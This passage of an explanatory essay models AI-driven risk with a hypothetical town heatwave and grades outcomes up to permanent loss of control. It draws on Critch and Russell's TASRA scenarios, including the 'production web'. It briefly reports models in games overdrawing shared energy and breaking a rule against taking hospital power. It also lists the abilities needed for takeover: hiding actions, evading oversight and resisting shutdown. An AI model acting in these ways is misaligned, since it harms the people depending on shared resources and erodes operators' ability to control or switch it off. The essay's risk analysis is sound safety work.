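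4. *No stopping point.* Tests can show whether a program cuts back when others run short. The results so far are discouraging but come from games. Some models overdrew a shared energy reserve, and others broke a written rule against taking power from hospitals and homes, so the barrier should be a physical limit that holds the site to 20 megawatts in a shortage. It has failed if the site's meter stays above 20.

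5. *Weak protection.* Only a drill can show whether the town could protect itself. It needs a rule that serves homes and pumps first, and an operator with the authority and the means to enforce it. Unanswered calls are one sign of failure. Another is an operator who could disconnect the site but doesn't dare to, because the hospital's records or the pump program run there. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can keep the legal right to switch a system off after they have lost any workable way to manage without it.

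The heat drains the battery, strains the neighbouring grids and dries up the recycled water, so several of these barriers are likely to fail together. Software can have the same effect. If all four programs use one supplier's weather forecast, a single error in it could empty both the battery and the tank.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures with a common cause from cascades, in which one failure leads to another. The difference affects what the town should buy. If a power failure stops the pump, that is a cascade, and a generator at the waterworks would keep the pump running. But the generator wouldn't help if the drought had dried up the river.

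Timing matters as much as the choice of barrier. An operator who blocks the sale at 9 am saves the battery's charge for the afternoon. Switching off the purchasing program at 4 pm prevents the next bad purchase but doesn't refill the battery.

### A shortage, a disaster or a permanent loss

The most likely result is a costly shortage. The town lacks 100 megawatt-hours over the afternoon. If it can buy emergency power at $2,000 per megawatt-hour, the bill is $200,000, or $5 for each of 40,000 homes. If it can't, people go without some of their air conditioning until the evening, which is dangerous for a few and unpleasant for the rest. The battery can recharge overnight, and the town can change the rules before the next hot day.

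For a regional disaster, the same programs would have to fail in many towns during the same heatwave, so that no town could help another. If the power then stayed off for days, pumps and phone networks would stop, and without phones the repairs would take longer. Many people could die, but the weather would eventually cool, and crews from elsewhere could bring generators and restart the equipment by hand. To judge how likely such a disaster is, an analyst would need to know how many towns share the same software and how long their pumps can run on backup power.

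Loss of control would be permanent only if people couldn't regain it even after the heat had passed, and nothing in the summer story would stop them from doing so. For the loss to be permanent, the software would have to keep its power stations and data centres running without people, or people would have to depend on it so heavily that they could never switch it off. A slow recovery wouldn't be enough to establish permanent loss because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, failing to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

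According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judges that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The article adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so analysts will have to repeat this assessment as models improve.

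Suppose the town has a 30% chance of a shortage in a given summer, a 5% chance that a shortage becomes part of a regional disaster, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a disaster leads to permanent loss of control. The overall chances of the three outcomes are then 30%, 1.5% and 0.0015%. Years of grid records could make the 30% estimate fairly reliable but would provide almost no evidence about the 1 in 1,000 estimate.

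### When nobody in particular is responsible

After the summer shortage, the owners of the battery, the computing site and the waterworks could each show that their program had worked as intended, so an investigator who looked at one program at a time would find nothing to fix.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale risks by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they act deliberately. They borrow the method from fault trees, which safety engineers use to make sure that every possible failure falls under some branch. They admit that completeness alone isn't very useful, since sorting accidents by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

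The first of the six types covers harm for which nobody is primarily responsible. A real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. A drained reservoir would be harder to restore than share prices, which can recover in minutes, because it needs rain to refill.

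In one of the paper's fictional stories, employers use a public algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of them can't find work and steal to meet their basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look correct. A group of people has lost its income, though no employer or police officer planned this.

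In another story, the "production web", companies adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces them, because slower competitors go out of business. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until as a group they need nothing from outside. At first they supply people with cheap goods. Later they have no commercial reason to, and they use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By then people depend on the companies and can't agree on when or how to stop them.

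None of these companies has extinction as an objective, so the story directly challenges the first item on RAND's list. It does include something close to the fourth, since the web no longer needs people, but this is the least certain step. Critch and Russell support it with comparisons, such as colonies that grew independent enough to revolt and oil companies that governments have struggled to regulate. But colonies had their own populations, and oil companies still need workers and customers. The story also requires regulators to fail for years while the effects become steadily more visible.

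Analysts can test parts of the scenario long before it ends. For instance, governments could track how much automated companies buy from one another and how much they still buy from people. If the share bought from people kept shrinking in mining, energy and chip-making at once, the web of automated companies would be forming. Critch and Russell suggest that companies report their use of computing power, much as they report their use of money or controlled substances, and that a regulator be able to examine how systems interact worldwide.

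In the town, the grid operator could do the same job on a smaller scale. It would need to see every program's purchases before they took effect and have the authority to refuse the sale that would empty the battery.
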